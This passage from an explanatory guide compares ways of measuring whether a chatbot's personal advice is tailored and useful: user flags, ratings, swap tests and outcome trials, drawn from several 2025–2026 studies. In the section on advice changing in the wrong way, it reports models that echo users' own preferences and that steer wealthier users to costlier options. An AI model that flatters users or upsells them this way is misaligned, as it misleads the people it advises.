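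Readers can also catch mistakes that no outside expert could, such as a summary of their medicines that confuses two of them.

Changes in the flag rate are often more informative than its level. If the button, the users and their habits stay the same, the unknown flagging sensitivity affects both versions of a product equally. With as many suggestions per version as in the Mental Health America study, a rise from 0.65% to 0.80% would be about 2.7 times its standard error, assuming that flags are independent, which is enough to justify an investigation. A fall is harder to interpret because the new version may be safer or just more pleasant, and the experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that safety and pleasantness can be very different. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions would rule out a change in who was using the product, but it would not show whether the new version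 was safer or just more pleasant.

Flags give developers cases to study. Mental Health America's users flagged a few dozen suggestions that repeated the users' harshest words about themselves, a fault the researchers might not have thought to look for. A developer can turn a flagged case into a test and search unflagged replies for the same pattern to find out how common it is. They can also ask the person who flagged the reply what was wrong with it and whether they had already acted on the advice.

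## Why few flags do not show that advice is personal or useful

A list of pros and cons offends nobody, so a reader has little reason to flag it. A reader who sees only one reply also cannot tell that thousands of other people got the same list. A wrong assumption is easier to notice, because a parent who reads "nothing ties you down" knows that the chatbot has guessed wrong.

Generic advice is therefore probably the fault that readers flag least. Suppose readers notice that a suggestion is generic 10% of the time, think a button labelled "Flag inappropriate" covers this in 10% of those cases, and press it 20% of the time when they think it does. They would then flag 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, of generic suggestions. With these invented numbers, a tool that gave only generic suggestions would have a lower flag rate than the 0.65% in the Mental Health America study.

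### Asking people directly

Researchers can instead ask everyone whether the advice was generic. *Tailored to you*, which Google DeepMind published in September 2026, asked people this after they had discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first kept no information between sessions, the second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. The results cover the 992 people who completed all five sessions.

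At the end, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, including one that the replies were generic and one that they felt personalised. On the combined score, participants rated the chatbot with memory 0.80 points more personalised than the one without personal information, and the chatbot with the questionnaire 0.94 points more. After each session, participants also rated how appropriate the chatbot's behaviour was, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Since appropriateness ratings from every participant did not reflect the difference in personalisation, presses of a button labelled "Flag inappropriate" are even less likely to reflect it.

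People also did not find the personalised chatbots more useful or competent. Ratings of both qualities rose over the five days at a similar pace in all three groups. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions of 54 people who used an exercise app for four weeks. For 26 of them, the app included a coach called Beebo, which ran on GPT-4o and helped them make and adjust weekly plans. The other 28 had a version with plans, reminders and a progress display, but no language model. This group typed answers to the same questions about their goals and obstacles, but the app never used them. Everyone rated the advice after setting up the app and again at the end.

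| Agreement, from 1 to 5 | With the coach, start and end | Without the coach, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was generic | 2.19 and 2.58 | 2.79 and 2.79 |
| The advice was personalised | 4.58 and 4.23 | 3.82 and 4.00 |
| My situation and concerns were understood | 4.38 and 3.88 | 3.43 and 2.71 |

People without the coach got very little advice from their app, and one said it offered no workout ideas, guidance or tips. Yet by the end, they rated their advice as almost as personalised as people with the coach rated theirs. They may have been rating the weekly plans they had written themselves.

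The groups differed much more on the statement about being understood. Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on the survey, but the standard deviations they published allow a rough check. The final gap of 1.17 points in feeling understood is nearly four times its standard error, while the final gaps on the other two statements are smaller than their standard errors. A developer who asks only whether advice was "personalised" could get a high score from an app that has almost no information about its users.

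Beebo's score for generic advice rose over the four weeks. The increase could be due to chance, but some participants complained that Beebo repeated itself, and one said it tended to repeat back whatever they had just told it. Someone who hears from the same coach every day can notice repetition that can't be seen in a single reply.

Both groups became more active. The share who met the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled, from 36% to 72%. Daily steps increased somewhat less among people with the coach than among those without it, but the difference was not significant. The researchers calculate that they would have needed at least 352 people to detect a small effect. People with the coach made more varied plans and became more convinced that their exercise was doing them good, which might matter over more than four weeks.

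### How a swap test works

Outside judges can also mistake good general advice for personal advice. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well models that score replies could pick the one that met a particular user's needs. Without any information about the user, the models were right 70–75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Clear, constructive replies with practical steps tend to suit most people better, so a judge can often pick the right one without knowing who it is for.

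A swap test avoids this problem. The tester gives a model the same question from two people whose circumstances call for different advice, then checks whether the advice changes in the right way. For the job offer, both people have been offered 15% more pay in another city. One could be the parent, who has a partner out of work, a daughter about to change schools and a house to sell. The other could be a graduate who rents a room and has nobody to support.

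Before reading any replies, the tester writes down how they should differ. The graduate can try the new city for a year because moving back would be easy. The parent needs to find out whether the partner could get work there and the daughter could get a school place, and might ask about renting out the house before selling it. The model doesn't have to tell the graduate to go and the parent to stay, since a family living on one salary may have a better reason to take a 15% raise than a graduate does.

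Suppose the model tells one of them, "As a parent, you should list the pros and cons and compare the cost of living," and tells the other, "As a recent graduate, you should list the pros and cons and compare the cost of living." Both replies mention a personal detail, but the advice that follows is identical. A model that tailored its advice would tell the parent not to sell the house until the partner had some prospect of work, and might tell the graduate to accept and take a short lease.

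To measure this, the tester removes identifying details from each reply and leaves the recommendation, reasons and next steps. Otherwise a judge could match replies to people just by looking for the word "daughter". The judge then scores each reply out of 10 for each person. The table gives invented scores for two models.

| Reply | Score for the parent | Score for the graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's reply to the parent | 6 | 6 |
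| Model 1's reply to the graduate | 6 | 6 |
| Model 2's reply to the parent | 8 | 4 |
| Model 2's reply to the graduate | 3 | 9 |

The benefit of tailoring is the average score for the right person minus the average score for the wrong one:

swap gain = (8 + 9)/2 − (4 + 3)/2 = 5

Model 1's gain is 0. It would still be 0 if the model wrote excellent general advice that scored 8 in every cell, because general quality cancels out. The specificity score from the 2023 study of reframes lacks this property, because a reply can raise that score by repeating the user's words.

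A high swap gain doesn't prove the advice is good. Replies that scored 4 for the right person and 1 for the wrong one would have a gain of 3, so the tester should report the scores as well. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in a method for choosing which of a user's saved records to give a model. The method swaps one record for a comparable record from someone else and measures how much more the user's own record helps, but gives no credit unless the user's profile also does better than no profile.

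A model's answers to the same person can vary, so the tester should repeat each question. If a model recommended accepting in 18 of 20 runs for the graduate and 8 of 20 for the parent, the gap of 50 percentage points would be nearly four times its standard error. The tester should also change irrelevant facts, such as the person's football team, and check that the advice stays the same.

Testers can vary the swap in other ways. *PRIME* (2025) replaces a user's profile with those of similar, moderately similar and dissimilar users. If a model uses the profile, its results should get worse as the substitute becomes less like the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares results with a matching profile, a mismatched profile and no profile. This can show whether a model responds to the profile's content or only to its presence.

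The instructions in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) require a model to choose one side and answer in two to four sentences. This makes changes in advice easy to count, but it keeps the model from asking a clarifying question, which would often be the best reply to the one-line version of the job question.

### When advice changes in the wrong way

Advice can depend heavily on personal facts and still be no better for it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* looked at cases in which a model had sided with a preference in the user's profile. When the researchers reversed the preference, 94.8% of the replies switched sides. The models were using the profile, but someone who asks which of two options is better learns nothing from a reply that repeats their own opinion.

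*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested 13 models as personal agents for matched users who differed in wealth. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area with usable results. For flights, access to personal information raised the recommended price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users. For insurance, it raised the price by $172 for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for low-income users. Some of this could be good tailoring, since a wealthy traveller may happily pay to avoid a long layover. But wealth alone is not a reason to need a more expensive insurance policy, so the tester would have to check what the extra money bought.

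Deciding which changes are right can take expert knowledge. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), six models gave advice on quitting smoking to users of different ages and levels of expertise. All six mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. According to the study, this was partly appropriate because the teenagers were minors, though it looks like a serious omission. Five of the models also gave experts fewer facts than they gave novices. A count of facts can't show whether that change was good, because an expert may not need the basics repeated but could also miss something important that the model left out.

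### A trial of whether the advice helped

A swap test shows whether advice fits a person on paper. In a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues studied what people did with advice and how they felt afterwards. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

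In eight of the groups, people discussed a problem in the area they had chosen. These groups covered every combination of three choices, a design that researchers write as 2×2×2:

- The model's instructions either stressed safety or said little about it.
- The instructions asked for either specific, actionable advice or general advice.
- The model either saw the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers, or saw none of them.

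People in the ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants completed a follow-up survey.

At that point, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. They were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Of the three choices, only access to personal information reliably changed the share who followed the advice, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. That difference is about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double this estimate. Asking the model for specific, actionable advice made no reliable difference.

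The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies, but this gap had disappeared by the follow-up. At follow-up, people advised by a model with access to personal information scored slightly higher than people advised by a model without it, but no higher than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information probably offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem rather than adding a benefit of its own.

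People who followed the advice rated it about 1 point out of 5 higher for making them feel better. But the difference was just as large for people who followed advice about their hobbies. Those who followed advice of either kind may have been more motivated to begin with, or may have wanted to give the researchers a positive answer.

The researchers judged only 0.09% of replies potentially harmful and blocked them, and most people acted on the advice they received. Those two facts do not prove that the product was successful, because on the researchers' measure a conversation about a personal problem did no more lasting good than one about gardening or football.

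The result doesn't show that the advice was useless. GPT-4o also gave advice in the hobby conversations, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, and the study had no group without conversations. The score was also very broad because it averaged ten questionnaires. The advice could help someone get a job interview or settle an argument with a sister without changing that average much.

One conversation also can't show what happens when people ask the same chatbot for advice every day for a year, or when it has saved notes on hundreds of conversations. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that such a chatbot could have more influence over what people do. Their participants mostly raised fairly minor problems, and the researchers had told them to treat the advice with caution. The study is therefore weak evidence about people in crisis or people who already trust a chatbot a great deal.

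*Tailored to you* covers five conversations, and its results on advice go in the opposite direction. After the first session, people with the memory chatbot were 0.34 points out of 7 less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary one. For people with the questionnaire chatbot, the gap was 0.39 points but had roughly halved by the fifth session. The two studies measured different things, since people reported what they intended to do in one and what they had done in the other.

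The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This can't easily explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had no memories to draw on in the first session. But it had the same personalisation instructions as the questionnaire chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference. A comparison between versions of a chatbot is easier to interpret if the instructions stay the same and only the facts about the user change.

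### Following advice more without getting better advice

The total benefit of advice depends on how many people follow it and how much it is worth to those who do:

benefit = number of people who follow × average worth to each of them

Suppose advice to accept a job is right for 60% of the people who get it and wrong for the rest. Those it suits gain 2 points by following it, and the others lose 4, so people who follow it lose an average of 0.4 points (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4). If personal details make the same advice more persuasive and raise the share who follow it from 73.6% to 77.7%, 41 more people in every 1,000 follow it, and those 1,000 people lose about 16 more points in total.

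But suppose the personal details improve the advice, so that it is right for 80% of people. The advice is then worth 0.8 points on average, and the group is far better off. The developer would see the same rise from 73.6% to 77.7% in both cases, and flags might not help the developer tell them apart.

To separate the two cases, researchers need to know whether the advice was good before they count who followed it. *Tailored to you* included a small test of this kind. After the last session, participants listed possible uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used the personalised chatbots did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. Those who had used the memory chatbot accepted about 0.5 more sound suggestions on average, though the researchers did not correct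 this result for the number of comparisons they made. Listing uses for a paperclip is very different from getting relationship advice, but the same method could work with advice that experts had graded in advance.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, recommends reporting how much people trust advice separately from how much it changes their decisions. It cites earlier research in which people placed more emotional trust in an AI adviser that gave worse advice.

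### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | What it can detect | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Insults and obvious errors in real use | Very little | Readers rarely flag bland advice |
| Direct ratings | Whether advice seemed generic, wrong about the reader or hard to relate to | A little time from each person asked | People may be rating the tone, or a plan they wrote themselves |
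| Swap tests | Whether the right facts change the advice in the right way | Expert time to write cases and judge replies | Test cases include facts that real users leave out |
| Later outcomes | Whether people acted on advice and were better off | Many people and weeks of waiting | A broad score can miss real help, and people may follow bad advice |

Later outcomes are the closest to what a user wants, but measuring them requires the largest studies. A trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73.6% to 77.7%. The UK trial had slightly under 1,000 in each group for that comparison. A developer might run such a trial to decide whether to introduce memory, but it would be impractical to run one for every change in wording.

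Direct ratings are much cheaper to collect, but the developer has to ask a random sample of users rather than rely on volunteers. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared replies written with and without a user's profile, and grouped users by how they tend to give feedback. Expressive users preferred the replies based on their profile 62.8% of the time, while silent users preferred them only 39.5% of the time. If a developer heard mostly from expressive users, personalisation would seem more popular than it was.

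Preferences also depend on what the evaluator knows about the user. In the same study, evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. Evaluators who could see the profile still preferred that reply slightly more often than not, in 54.8% of comparisons. Evaluators without the profile therefore undervalued the tailoring.

A model can do well on a swap test and still give generic advice in practice, because the tester supplies facts that many users would never think to mention. The tester can check for this by also sending the one-line question on its own and seeing whether the model asks about dependants or housing. A separate check for invented facts is also useful, because a reply can change in the right way and still contain a false statement about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) does this by listing every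 claim a reply makes about the user and comparing it with what the user has said.

The measures can also improve each other. A developer following up with people who had job offers could ask what they wish the chatbot had asked them. If several mentioned a partner's job or a school place, the developer could add those facts to the next swap test.
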